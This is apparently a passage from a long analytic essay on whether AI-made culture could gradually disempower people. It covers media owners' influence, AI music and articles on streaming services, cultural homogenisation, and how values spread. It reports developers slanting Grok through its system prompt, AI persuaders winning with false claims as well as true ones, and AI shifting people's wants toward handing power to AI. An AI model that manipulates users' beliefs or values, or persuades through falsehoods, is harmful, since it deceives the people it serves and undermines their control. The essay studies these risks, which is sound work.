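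Giving the paper away brought in readers who would not have paid for its politics, including many from the centre and the left. The three researchers compared its text with that of a mainstream rival and found that it favoured the right in its choice and coverage of stories. They then compared changes in readership and voting across the country. Right-wing parties did 2.1 percentage points better in places at the 75th percentile of exposure to the paper than in places at the 25th. Turnout did not change, so the paper seems to have persuaded people to vote differently. Its distribution was not random, but the result held up when the researchers used pre-launch readership patterns to account for the possibility that right-wing towns had simply taken more copies.

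A loss of $27 million would ruin most newspapers, but an owner with $10 billion earning 5% a year could cover it with about a twentieth of her annual returns. If fortunes grew as Trammell and Patel expect, many more people could afford to run a national newspaper at a loss.

### Whose tastes are worth serving

Even where audiences pay and producers want their money, some tastes go unserved because too few people share them. Writing and filming a series costs the same whether a thousand people watch it or a million. If it costs $1 million and each fan will pay $10, a studio needs 100,000 fans to break even, so a group of 20,000 will have to watch something that a larger group wanted.

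The economist Joel Waldfogel found this effect in American radio. Cities with more Black residents had more stations aimed at them, and a larger share of Black residents listened to the radio. Martin and colleagues found a version of it in local television news, where a station gives more coverage to members of Congress whose districts contain more of the station's viewers. People whose district makes up only a small part of a television market are less able to identify their representative.

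AI could help people with unusual tastes a great deal. If it cut the cost of the series to $10,000, a thousand fans could fund it with $10 each, and producers could serve tastes that no studio would consider today. The fans would still need that money, whereas even at the old price a billionaire could have paid for a series that nobody else would watch.

### What a few rich owners could do

A patron can pay for work that would never sell, but the commenter who brought up Voltaire doubts that outspending everyone else would give patrons much control. Suppose AI systems controlled most of the economy, and groups favouring AI interests funded 99% of the systems making content while groups favouring human interests funded 1%. The commenter thinks the smaller budget might still produce work that is nearly as engaging as anything can be. People would then choose according to which message appealed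 to them.

If this is right, a human billionaire would find it just as hard to drown out smaller rivals. But the argument covers only the quality of the work. *Israel Hayom* gained its readers largely through free copies and wide distribution, and a rival with equally good writers and 1% of the money could not have matched that reach.

Someone who buys an existing outlet also gets its audience. Vincent Bolloré, a French industrialist with conservative Catholic views, took over the Canal+ television group in 2015. Cagé, Hengel and colleagues (2022) found in *Hosting Media Bias* that the group's news channel, CNews, gave guests from the radical right 7.4% of its airtime in 2013–14 and nearly 15 percentage points more by 2019–20. Bolloré's group has also bought a large magazine publisher and the book publisher Hachette (Index on Censorship, *How a billionaire mogul pushed France's media to the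 right*, 2025).

Audience demand may have contributed to the change at CNews, even though it looks like an owner imposing his views. Marine Le Pen, the main candidate of the radical right, won 21% of the first-round vote in the 2017 presidential election, so the old channel had probably underserved her supporters. The International Press Institute (IPI) reports that CNews became France's leading news channel in June 2024. Bolloré could serve a neglected audience and promote his own convictions at the same time, and the viewing figures can't show which mattered more to him.

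The staff had little power to stop him. *Political Bias in the Media* (Cagé, Hengel and colleagues, 2025) followed thousands of journalists as they moved between French television and radio outlets from 2002 to 2020. Outlet-level decisions accounted for three-quarters of the differences in political coverage, and the journalists' own preferences for only a small part. Many journalists left after a major takeover, while those who stayed mostly adapted to the new line. Their salaries show that this compliance cost the owner almost nothing, because journalists in a shrinking industry had few other jobs to go to.

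Resignations still cause an owner some trouble. When Bolloré's group imposed a new editor on the *Journal du Dimanche*, a Sunday newspaper, its journalists went on strike for forty days. The editor took the job anyway, but the owner had to do without most of his newsroom for a while and then rebuild it. Kulveit and colleagues describe this implicit human influence, which would disappear if AI systems wrote the newspaper and followed any editorial line.

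### Changing what an AI model says

An AI developer can influence culture more than a television owner can, because millions of people may ask the same model their questions. The easiest way to change its answers is to edit the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. Developers can also train the model further, which takes longer and is harder for outsiders to detect.

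Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, is the best-documented case. In February 2025, users discovered an instruction in its prompt to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. The company blamed an employee and removed the instruction. In May, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when people on X asked about unrelated subjects. xAI said someone had changed the prompt without authorisation to make Grok give a particular response on a political topic, and the company started publishing its prompts.

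Musk complained in June that Grok was repeating what the established media said. In early July xAI instructed it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if it could support them. Within days Grok was praising Hitler. xAI withdrew the instruction and later apologised. A new version released that week sometimes looked up Musk's posts before answering questions about contested subjects such as the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. xAI said it had not intended this and changed the prompt again.

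These episodes show that a developer can change a model's answers quickly, but not that it can change them precisely. Grok did not simply reflect its owner's opinions, since Musk himself complained about it. Public reaction also constrained xAI, as it had constrained Google in February 2024. Google had tuned Gemini's image generator to show a diverse range of people, and it drew Nazi-era German soldiers as people of several races. Google then stopped the model from generating pictures of people while the company worked on the problem. Both companies' mistakes were absurd enough to make the news, but a mild, consistent slant on taxation would have been much harder to notice.

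Governments can also decide what culture says. Chinese rules in force since August 2023 require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", and the Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot declines to discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. No developer can legally offer the Chinese public a version without the restriction, so customers' wishes have little effect.

In 2023 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues looked for less deliberate influence by putting questions from American opinion polls to nine language models. Models that had only learned to predict text gave answers closer to those of people with lower incomes and moderate politics. Training on human ratings moved the answers towards those of liberal, well-educated and richer people. That shift could have come from the raters, the written guidelines or the developer's own choices, and the study could not separate their effects.

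Maarten Buyl and colleagues asked models to describe several thousand political figures and measured how favourable the descriptions were. Models from Western and Chinese developers favoured different figures, and the same model gave different assessments in different languages. The difference between languages suggests that a model's assessments depend on the text it learns from as well as on who built it. Questionnaires are also an unreliable way to measure a model's politics, since Paul Röttger and colleagues found that models often answered differently when they could reply freely instead of having to pick an option. So there is good evidence that models differ in ways related to where and how developers build them, but much weaker evidence that they reflect the personal views of the people in charge.

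Davidson considers whether customers could force developers to provide truthful models. In a pessimistic version of his scenario, developers stop offering honest answers on topics where honesty makes them look bad, and most customers prefer flattery anyway. Smaller firms might sell truthful versions, but only if the few large developers kept supplying them with models. He finds this scenario coherent but not very likely. Models have to be accurate on questions whose answers people can check, and he thinks this accuracy might carry over to other questions. A developer's employees would also want the truth for themselves, but Davidson notes that the company could keep truthful models for internal use, which makes this reason less reassuring for everyone else.

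### When an owner can ignore the audience

A simple model shows what these cases have in common. Place an outlet's content on a scale from 0, which is what its audience wants, to 10, which is what the owner wants. Let c be the position the owner chooses. Moving away from the audience loses revenue of L × c², so small departures are cheap and large ones expensive. The owner also dislikes publishing things he disagrees with, and would pay V × (10 − c)² to avoid it. He does best by making the sum of the two as small as possible, which gives

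c = 10 × V/(L + V)

If L is $3 million and V is $1 million, he chooses 2.5, fairly close to the audience. If the audience becomes less likely to leave, so that L falls to a ninth of its value, he moves to 7.5. He also moves to 7.5 if L stays at $3 million but he becomes so rich that each dollar matters only a ninth as much to him, because V then rises to $9 million. An owner who wants only profit has a V of zero and gives the audience exactly what it wants. The model leaves out production costs, which explain part of what Sinclair did.

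L is high when people pay for culture themselves, notice what they are getting and have good alternatives. A subscriber who can cancel and read another paper has some power over the owner. A person who asks one chatbot about everything has less, because she sees only her own conversation and may have nothing to compare it with. L also depends on how much money the audience has, since an owner loses little when people with nothing to spend leave.

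If a small group owned most of the machines, both terms would therefore move in the owners' favour. Most people would bring in little revenue, which the owners could easily afford to lose. Davidson's first premise would still be true, but his conclusion would hold only for the people who owned the machines. Broad ownership would give producers a reason to serve far more people. Cheap AI production would also give dissatisfied audiences more alternatives, provided they could find them among everything else on offer.

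## If AI systems make most of the culture on offer, what do people take in?

Davidson accepts that AI systems will dominate the supply of culture, and bases his case on people controlling demand. A streaming service could fill up with AI-made songs that nobody plays, so the share of works that AI systems make is a poor measure of the share of attention those works get. Music has the best figures for both shares, because streaming services record every upload and every play.

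### Music

Deezer, a French streaming service, has run an AI detector on its uploads since January 2025. At that time about 10% of daily uploads were fully AI-made, according to The Next Web's *Over half the music uploaded to Deezer is now AI* (2026). In September 2025 Deezer (2025) counted 30,000 such tracks a day, or 28% of the total. By June 2026 it was receiving about 90,000 a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. The number was still close to 90,000 in November, so the rapid growth may have paused.

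Listening is much lower. Deezer (2026) puts fully AI-made tracks at 1% to 3% of all streams. Up to 85% of the streams on such tracks were fraudulent in 2025, compared with 8% across the whole catalogue. In a typical fraud, someone uploads many songs and has bots play them to collect royalties. Without the fraudulent streams, AI-made tracks would have 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams. The true figure could be somewhat higher, since 85% is the top of Deezer's range and comes from the previous year.

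Deezer attributes the low figure to its policy of keeping AI-made tracks out of recommendations and editorial playlists. But in April 2026 Apple Music's vice-president, Oliver Schusser, said that more than a third of tracks newly delivered to the service were fully AI-made and that they accounted for less than 0.5% of listening, according to iPhoneAddict's *Apple Music est submergé par les morceaux IA*. Engadget's *Tidal is banning AI-generated music entirely* (2026) describes Apple as only labelling these songs. Unless Apple also holds them back in ways it hasn't announced, Deezer's policy is probably not the main reason people rarely play them.

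These comparisons make AI-made music look less popular than it is, because they set new uploads against listening to everything recorded in the past century. IBTimes UK's *Tidal To Block up to 85,000 Songs Daily* (2026) reports that 43% of the tracks delivered to Tidal, a smaller service, over 90 days in autumn 2026 were fully AI-made, but tracks with an AI label made up only 6.3% of its catalogue. Many songs by people go unheard too. The data company Luminate counted 184 million tracks on streaming services in 2023, and about a quarter of them had no plays that year. But 96% of Tidal's AI-labelled tracks had no plays in three months, which is a much higher share even allowing for the shorter period.

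AI-made music can reach many people even if it makes up a small share of listening. Wendel (2026) reports in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* that 57% of the more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026 already had at least one fully AI-made track in their playlists. In a survey of streaming users in eight countries, 74% thought they had none. If the two groups were alike, at least 31% of listeners would have an AI-made track without knowing it. One such track among several hundred isn't much exposure, but the overlap suggests that listeners don't reliably screen these songs out.

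All these numbers depend on detectors. Deezer's detector looks for faint traces that music generators leave in the audio, which people usually can't hear. Deezer claims that it misses about 2 in every 1,000 AI-made tracks and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 human ones. Tidal uses software from Ircam Amplify, and *Tidal is banning all 'entirely' AI-generated tracks*, by Groves, reports that Ircam Amplify claims less than 1% false positives. Tidal has roughly 400 million tracks without an AI label, so a false positive rate of 1% would mean that about 4 million of the 27 million labelled tracks were really by people. These error rates come from Deezer and Ircam Amplify themselves, and both companies sell their detectors.

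The counts also leave out songs that people made with some help from AI. Alexis Lanternier, Deezer's chief executive, says such songs are harder to detect, according to Reuters' *Deezer to launch AI music filter as survey finds user demand*. They could become the larger category, and nobody has a good estimate of how much people listen to them.

### Articles, books and video

Web articles show a similar but smaller gap between supply and attention. In 2025 Graphite, a company that helps websites rank higher in search engines, ran an AI detector on 65,000 English-language articles from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. It counted an article as AI-made if the detector attributed more than half of the text to AI. By that measure, AI-made articles overtook human ones in November 2024 and then stayed at about half of new articles. But they made up only 14% of the articles Graphite found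 in Google's search results.

Graphite estimated its false positives by testing articles from before ChatGPT, almost all of which people must have written. The detector wrongly flagged 4.2% of them, and missed 0.6% of articles that Graphite had a model write. Correcting for both errors would lower the AI-made share of new articles from 50% to 48%, and of search results from 14% to about 10%. The search figure falls more because false positives matter more where AI-made work is rare. Many publishers block Common Crawl, so the archive probably contains too little professional journalism. The search figure also doesn't measure how many people read the articles.

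AI-made books are harder to count. In September 2023 Amazon limited authors to self-publishing three new titles a day, which would affect few human writers. The economists Imke Reimers and Joel Waldfogel estimate that the number of new books on Amazon roughly tripled after language models became widely available, while the average new book attracted less interest. If people had kept writing as many books without AI as before, about two-thirds of new titles would now involve AI. This share is an inference from the total, since nobody tested the books themselves for AI writing.

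AI-made work seems to have come closest to a large audience in video. Kapwing, which sells video-editing software, opened a new YouTube account in 2025 and looked at the first 500 short videos that YouTube showed it. It classed 104 of them, or 21%, as "AI slop", meaning careless AI-made videos designed to collect views. Kapwing also looked at 15,000 of the world's most popular channels and found 278 that posted only AI slop. Those 278 channels had 63 billion lifetime views in total, less than a third of the 200 billion views that YouTube said its short videos averaged each day that year. A new account has no viewing history, so it may get more AI slop than a regular user does, but Kapwing's category leaves out carefully made AI videos.

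The difference from music may come from how people choose. Many listeners search for a song or artist they already know, whereas people scrolling through short videos watch what the platform shows them next. If that is the reason, what people take in will match what is on offer most closely where they choose least.

### Can people tell, and does it matter to them?

In a survey that Ipsos carried out for Deezer in October 2025, 97% of 9,000 adults failed a blind test with two AI-made songs and one human-made song. Someone guessing separately about each song would get all three right 12.5% of the time. If passing meant getting all three right, people did worse than chance, perhaps because the AI-made songs sounded unusually human or the human-made one unusually artificial. The test is good evidence that some AI-made songs can fool most people, but not that a typical one would.

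Brian Porter and Edouard Machery (2024) ran a more careful test with poetry. They had GPT-3.5 imitate ten well-known poets, including Shakespeare and Sylvia Plath, and asked 1,634 people which poems humans had written. The participants were right 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. In a second experiment, people who knew nothing about the poems' origin rated the AI-made ones higher on most qualities. People who believed a poem was AI-made rated it lower, whoever had written it. Most participants didn't read poetry often, and Porter and Machery suggest that non-experts liked the imitations because they were easier to understand.

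Experts are harder to please, though that may change. Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon (2025) asked trained writers to compare short passages in the styles of 50 award-winning authors. The experts strongly preferred human imitations to those of ordinary chatbots. When the researchers trained a model further on an author's complete works, the experts preferred the model's version. Detection software flagged 97% of the ordinary chatbots' passages but only 3% of those from the further-trained models, which cost about $81 per author to produce. The passages were at most a few hundred words long, so the experiment doesn't show that a model could hold a reader's interest through a novel.

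Labelling a work as AI-made lowers people's opinion of it more reliably than it changes what they do. Martin Abel and Reed Johnson gave about 650 Americans the first half of a short story written by ChatGPT, and told half of them that a human had written it. Participants who knew that it was AI-made called it more predictable and less authentic, but they were willing to give up as much money and time to read the ending as the other group. Afterwards, nearly 40% of those who thought a human had written it said they would have paid less for a story by AI.

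Abel and Johnson's result fits Imas' experiment with art prints, since a story on a screen is more like one of his 500 copies than a unique print. Lanternier told Reuters that Deezer's users replay AI-made songs they like as they would any other song, but feel much less attached to the artists. Weaker attachment would hurt concert ticket sales and fan clubs more than streaming.

People's answers to surveys about AI music probably predict their behaviour best where they can see a label when they choose. Without one, many of them will go on listening to AI-made songs by mistake. In 2026, 43% of streaming users said they would skip a fully AI-made track without listening, while 61% said they would listen to one at least once out of curiosity, according to Music Week's *Deezer/Ipsos survey reveals 1 in 2 users now have AI music* (2026). A year earlier, Deezer (2025) reported that 69% of respondents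 wanted services to pay less for AI-made music than for human-made music. Luminate found that interest in AI music fell between May and November and that about a third of people were indifferent, according to Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026).

### Does AI make culture more uniform?

If a few models write much of what people read, the number of works could grow while the range of ideas in them shrinks. In an experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024), 293 people wrote very short stories, some with plot ideas from GPT-4. Readers found the AI-assisted stories more creative and better written, and the less creative writers gained most. But the assisted stories were also more like each other.

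Vishakh Padmakumar and He He found that people who wrote essays with a model trained only to predict text produced work as varied as that of people writing alone. Essays written with a version also trained on human feedback were more alike. Nearly all commercial chatbots have had such training. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models from different developers to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Almost all the answers described time as a river or a weaver, so switching to a competitor's model would have given a writer little variety.

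Some cultures may lose more than others. Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha had Indian and American participants write about subjects such as food and festivals, with or without an AI system that suggested how to continue. The suggestions moved Indian participants' writing towards American styles, and saved Americans more effort than Indians.

There is also evidence that AI can lead people to try new things. After a computer program beat the best human players of the board game Go in 2016, professionals began to play more novel moves, and their decisions improved. Go has a clear winner, so players could see which unfamiliar moves worked, whereas fiction and songs have no such test. The writing experiments, though, were short and used a model's default output. A studio that wanted something unusual could ask for it, and would have a reason to if audiences got bored with everything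 else.

### How far 1% of the funding could go

The commenter on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* who discussed Voltaire thinks that engagement could saturate, so that 1% of the funding would buy nearly as much of it as 99%. A simple formula shows what this depends on. Let x be one side's share of the funding, and let its engagement, on a scale from 0 to 1, be

engagement = x/(x + k)

where k is the share of funding that makes a side's work half as engaging as possible. If k is small, a little money goes most of the way and the rest adds almost nothing. The table also assumes that people divide their time in proportion to engagement.

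| k | Engagement with 1% of funding | Engagement with 99% | Smaller side's audience | Extra appeal it needs for half the audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.91 | 0.999 | 48% | 1.1 times |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 34% | 2 times |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 9% | 10 times |

The smaller side could make up for weaker work with a message that people prefer. The last column shows how much more appealing that message has to be to win half the audience. It has to be only 10% more appealing in the first row but ten times as appealing in the last, which would be hard for any message to achieve.

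The commenter also hopes, but is not certain, that truth would help. Voltaire may have succeeded partly because he was right about many things, and AI systems competing in a free market of ideas might persuade people to give up power only if that were the right choice. This hope goes well beyond the formula, in which a false message that people like does as well as a true one.

Nobody has measured k, but the experiments with text suggest that it is small for short pieces, since any political group can afford $81. Films and games cost more, but k should fall for them too as total spending grows, because quality depends on how much a side spends, not on its share of the total. If it takes $1 billion a year to make work half as engaging as it could be, k is 0.1 when the two sides together spend $10 billion and 0.001 when they spend $1 trillion. Economic growth would therefore help the smaller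 side, unless audiences came to expect more as the best work improved.

Even with a small k, the smaller side needs people to come across its work. Suppose both sides make equally good films, people watch whatever they see advertised, and the richer side buys 99 of every 100 advertisements. The smaller side then gets 1% of the audience. Reach may also have diminishing returns, since someone who has seen a trailer ten times learns nothing from the eleventh. But people have limited time, and a rich buyer can bid up the price of advertisements until a poor one can afford very few. AI-made music has shown that uploading in bulk is a much weaker way to get attention. Bots can raise a song's play count, which might win it a place in charts or recommendations, but Apple excluded about 2 billion manipulated streams in 2025, according to Gamereactor's *Apple Music wants to "keep music fair" during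 the time of AI*.

Personal tailoring could make k larger. A studio pays for an ordinary film once, however many people see it, but it has to pay for each viewer's version of a tailored one. Suppose the two sides together spend $100 billion a year on one billion people, with $1 per person coming from the smaller side and $99 from the larger. If work that is half as engaging as possible costs 10 cents per person, k is 0.001 and the two sides are nearly level. If it costs $10 per person, k is 0.1 and the smaller side is far behind. Falling computing costs would lower k, while richer tailoring, such as a companion that talks with someone for hours every day, would raise it. The smaller side could spend its money on fewer people, but it would have to give up on the rest. Experiments on persuasion provide evidence about how much tailoring changes people's minds, rather than how well it holds their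 attention.

The company that runs a platform can override all of this, because a track it deletes gets no engagement there, however much its makers spent on it. Tidal announced in November 2026 that it would remove about 29 million AI-made tracks from 9 December and reject 80,000 to 85,000 new ones a day. Bandcamp, a music shop and streaming site, already bans such music. By default, Spotify doesn't recommend artists whose identities appear to be AI-generated.

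So far these companies have mostly used their control against AI-made work, partly because fraud costs them money and human musicians object to sharing royalties. Neither reason would protect human-made work if the owner changed its mind or someone bought the company. Bolloré's takeover of Canal+ is an example from television. Deezer plans to leave more of the decision to listeners, who from December will be able to filter fully AI-made songs out of their own search results. The saturation argument works best on services like that, where a side with 1% of the funding needs only to appeal to the audience. If a service's owner favoured the better-funded side, audiences might be unable to find the other side's work, even if it was excellent.

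## Can culture change what the people who pay for it want?

The argument from demand treats people's wants as fixed, as economists usually do when they study markets. In his replies to *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit objects that culture largely sets those wants. If so, whoever has overwhelming power to produce culture can influence what consumers ask for. Economists use the term "endogenous preferences" for wants that the economy and culture help to form.

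Some wants come from biology, and culture probably can't change them much. Davidson argues that an ideology in favour of human death would fail with consumers because people have strong instincts to stay alive. But people also pay for many things that biology doesn't explain. *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* gives the example of the large crosses on Alpine summits, which people carried up the mountains even though the crosses met no need for food, warmth or safety.

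### Influence without money

Kulveit gives Elon Musk as one example. He says that anonymous accounts often influence right-wing discussion on X, and that some belong to people in India and Pakistan who live mainly on what they earn from their posts. Kulveit believes these people have influenced Musk's thinking, although Musk is more than ten million times as rich as they are. AI systems with no money might be able to do the same.

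Kulveit gives no evidence of what Musk would have believed without these accounts. X pays popular accounts according to their engagement, so the people running them have a reason to write what American conservatives already like to read. The accounts may have given Musk more of what he wanted without changing what he wanted, which would fit the argument from demand.

Davidson's main answer is again that people will own the AI systems that make culture. Nobody in the audience controls the accounts in Kulveit's example, but an AI system would have an owner who could tell it to stop. He adds that Musk is still exceptionally productive, and that ideas which were bad for Musk have generally reduced his influence.

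Kulveit also compares people after AGI to a five-year-old child. Her parents can usually change what she wants, sometimes by pressure but often by explaining the consequences or showing her something new. She will probably share their religion and their feelings about their country. Even if she had inherited a billion dollars, she would still believe most of what they told her. Kulveit thinks adults could be in a similar position with AI systems that understood the world much better than they did, and might need legal protection like a child's.

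The comparison assumes a very large difference in ability, and adults can leave a website more easily than a child can leave home. But it doesn't assume anyone means harm. Parents change their children's wants partly by telling them the truth, and most people are later glad of it. AI systems could also change what adults want without lying, and it would be hard to say whether those adults had lost influence or learned something.

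Ownership protects people's wants only if the owners use it that way. The commenter who asked why people already farm clickbait doubts that they would, because owners also want money and influence. Suppose a company could earn an extra $10 million a year from material that made its 100 million readers slightly more credulous, and each reader would pay $1 to avoid this. The harm totals $100 million, but if 100,000 of those readers own the company, they bear only $100,000 of it and collect the whole $10 million. They gain by approving the material, and so do the owners of every rival company.

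People could therefore own all the AI systems that make culture and still get a culture that few of them would have chosen. If all 100 million readers owned equal shares, they would bear the full $100 million and have a good reason to vote against the material, but they would first have to find out about the effect.

In the same exchange, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that culture and the economy are closely linked, but doesn't see why the link would keep both of them good when it could just as easily make both worse. He worries most that people will come to believe they should hand over as much power to AI as possible, as quickly as possible. Davidson replies that he doesn't consider human power guaranteed. He agrees that ordinary economic competition will shift culture towards handing over decisions, even if people stay rich, but he is unsure how worrying this would be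 if the AI systems never sought power. This is a substantial concession, because it means culture can change in an important way while the distribution of wealth stays the same.

### An older dispute about where wants come from

In *The Affluent Society* (1958), the economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued that companies create the wants that their goods satisfy, through advertising and by showing people what others have. He called this the dependence effect. He concluded that additional private goods could not be very urgent in a rich country, since people would not miss them if nobody made them. He wanted the government to spend more on public services instead.

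In his reply, *The 'Non Sequitur' of the 'Dependence Effect'* (1961), Friedrich Hayek agreed that people learn most of their wants from others, and thought that only the wants for food, shelter and sex were probably innate. But he denied that this makes the other wants unimportant. Nobody wanted novels before there were any, and schools teach children to enjoy literature, yet few people would call literature worthless.

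Kulveit could accept all of this, because his argument is about who influences people's wants and does not depend on learned wants being worthless. But Hayek's point shows that a change in wants is not necessarily a loss. People might value a taste they acquired from AI-made culture as much as readers value their taste for Jane Austen.

Hayek also argued that no producer can really determine what consumers want. Every company tries to, but its success depends on what all the other companies do and on many other influences. He thought the example of other consumers influences people much more than pressure from any one seller. He granted that Galbraith's conclusions would have some validity if a producer could decide what people want.

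AI could weaken both of these protections. Different developers' models often give much the same answers, as they did when Jiang and colleagues asked for metaphors about time, so competing companies can push people in the same direction. Other people's example would also matter less if people spent more time talking to chatbots and less with each other. People's wants could then drift in a direction that no company had chosen.

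In 1977 George Stigler and Gary Becker proposed that economists treat tastes as stable over time and similar between people, and explain behaviour by prices, incomes and what people have learned rather than by changes in taste. For example, someone who listens to a lot of classical music gets better at following it, so she enjoys each further hour more. She listens more and more, but her basic taste for enjoyment stays the same. They similarly explained advertising as changing what people believe a product will do for them.

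This approach is hard to prove wrong, because almost any change in taste can be explained as a change in skill or belief. But even if Stigler and Becker were right, Davidson's argument from demand works only if people's tastes and their beliefs about how to satisfy them are both hard to steer. Suppose a rich man wants to be admired, and AI-made culture convinces him that people admire those who give their fortunes to AI systems. He would spend his money differently, even though his basic taste hasn't changed.

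### How values pass from one generation to the next

Alberto Bisin and Thierry Verdier built a widely used model of how tastes and values spread, which they published in 2001. In a simple version, society has two rival traits, such as two religions, and each child has one parent. The parent passes on her own trait with probability d. If she fails, the child copies someone picked at random from the whole society. When a share q of people have a trait, the child of a parent who has it will also have it with probability

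d + (1 − d)·q

Parents in the two groups may differ in how often they succeed. If their success rates are d₁ and d₂, the first group's share in the next generation is

next q = q + q·(1 − q)·(d₁ − d₂)

For example, if a religious minority is 20% of the population, and its parents succeed 80% of the time while the majority's succeed 50% of the time, the minority grows to 24.8% in one generation.

In Bisin and Verdier's model, parents choose how much effort to put into passing on their values. They judge their children's lives by those values, so they want their children to share them, but teaching takes time and money. A child who copies a stranger will probably pick up the majority's values, so majority parents can make less effort, while minority parents have a reason to make more. The model therefore explains how a small religious group can survive for centuries among a much larger one.

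In this model, every influence on a child comes from a person who has one of the two traits. AI-made culture could add an influence from outside the population. The following illustration is a simplified model of that possibility, and is not Bisin and Verdier's own. Let q be the share of people who hold some value and d the weight of family, now the same for everyone. Of the influence that doesn't come from family, let s be the share that people do not steer, and let a be the share of this unsteered influence that favours the value. Everything else comes from other people, a share q of whom hold it. Then

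next q = d·q + (1 − d)·[(1 − s)·q + s·a]

which simplifies to

next q = q − (1 − d)·s·(q − a)

In each generation, the share of people who hold the value moves a fraction (1 − d)·s of the way from q towards a. Suppose that 80% of people hold the value, 20% of the unsteered influence favours it, and d is 0.7. If s is 0.5, the share falls to 71% after one generation and to about 51% after four. If s is 0.1, the share falls only to about 78% after one generation. The table shows how many generations it takes for the gap between q and a to halve.

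| Weight of family (d) | s = 0.1 | s = 0.5 | s = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 69 | 14 | 7 |
| 0.7 | 23 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 2 | Less than 1 |

If a generation lasts 30 years, the times in the middle row range from nearly 700 years to about 65. Strong family influence delays the change, but the population still ends up at a. Parents like those in Bisin and Verdier's model would try harder to pass on their values as those values became rarer, which could stop the decline before the values disappeared.

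Davidson and Kulveit in effect disagree about the size of s. If all cultural content depended on what audiences paid for, outside influence would reflect what people already valued, so s would be zero and q would never change. If AI systems made most of culture and audiences had little control over the values in it, s could be large. Nobody has measured s, and it probably differs a lot between areas such as religious belief and taste in clothes.

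Counting in generations may also be misleading. Davidson points out that culture often changes radically because older people die, and he doesn't expect them to die after AGI. In the formula, longer lives would mean fewer new generations and slower change. One reply is that old people lose most of their influence well before they die, as they stop working and lose touch with the places where culture is made. It also compares AI systems to mass immigration, because people would spend more and more of their time with these systems. Adults' values could then change even if no new generation replaces them.

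Brazilian television is an example of entertainment changing how people live. Soap operas on Globo, the network that dominated the genre, showed families much smaller than most Brazilian families at the time. Globo's signal reached different areas in different years, so Eliana La Ferrara, Alberto Chong and Suzanne Duryea (2012) could use census data from 1970 to 1991 to estimate its effect. Women in areas that received Globo had significantly fewer children, and the effect was strongest among poorer women.

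Viewers presumably watched the programmes for the romance and the plots rather than for the small families they showed. The programmes could therefore satisfy demand completely and still change a decision as important as how many children to have. Many women may already have wanted fewer children and learned from television that this was acceptable. Stigler and Becker would have preferred that explanation, and the census data can't rule it out.

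### How well AI systems persuade

One commenter told Davidson that he hadn't thought enough about what extremely persuasive AI would do to the world. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) have since tested 19 existing models in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Each of 76,977 British adults talked to one model, which tried to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation.

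In this trial, models told to provide facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 points for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. Giving a model information about the person it was talking to, or training it to use such information, added only about 0.4 points, though expensive personal tailoring might still help to hold someone's attention.

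Persuading people well also didn't require an expensive model. Hackenburg and colleagues had a small open model write at least twelve possible replies at each turn and used a second model to pick the most persuasive one. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, which matched a much larger version of GPT-4o. Groups with little money could therefore persuade people almost as well as rich groups, if they could reach those people. But the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

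A later study by the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*). It paired 6,923 people with an AI system or a human for text conversations, without telling them which. The table shows how far each kind of persuader moved people's views on British policy questions, compared with a chat about something unrelated.

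| Persuader | Preparation | Shift in agreement (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | Three hours of practice conversations | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | About eight hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| Debaters who returned for coaching | About eight more hours, studying the AI that beat them | 9.7 |
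| AI systems | Instructions to provide information | About 13 |

Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group of persuaders. In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, while canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity raised it by 7 pence.

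The advantage seems to come from speed. AI systems answered in under a second with almost 300 words, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. AI systems limited to human speed and length did no better than the coached debaters, and they made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37.

False claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as true ones, and participants could hardly tell when their partner was making things up. This counts against the hope, raised by the commenter who discussed Voltaire, that truth will help the better side win. Truth did little in a 14-minute conversation, but it may still help over years of public argument, when other people have time to check the claims.

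### How long the effects last

In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again, in a follow-up they had not preregistered. Among the 2,782 people who rated their opinions again, five to ten months after the conversation, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. People who had talked about the charity received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, and neither kind of persuader had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

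Studies with shorter follow-ups found that more of the effect lasted. In the 2025 trial, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024) had people debate a model about a conspiracy theory they believed in. Participants' belief in the theory fell by about a fifth on average, and the reduction was just as large two months later. People may retain a specific correction longer than a general opinion about policy because they can remember the fact that changed their mind.

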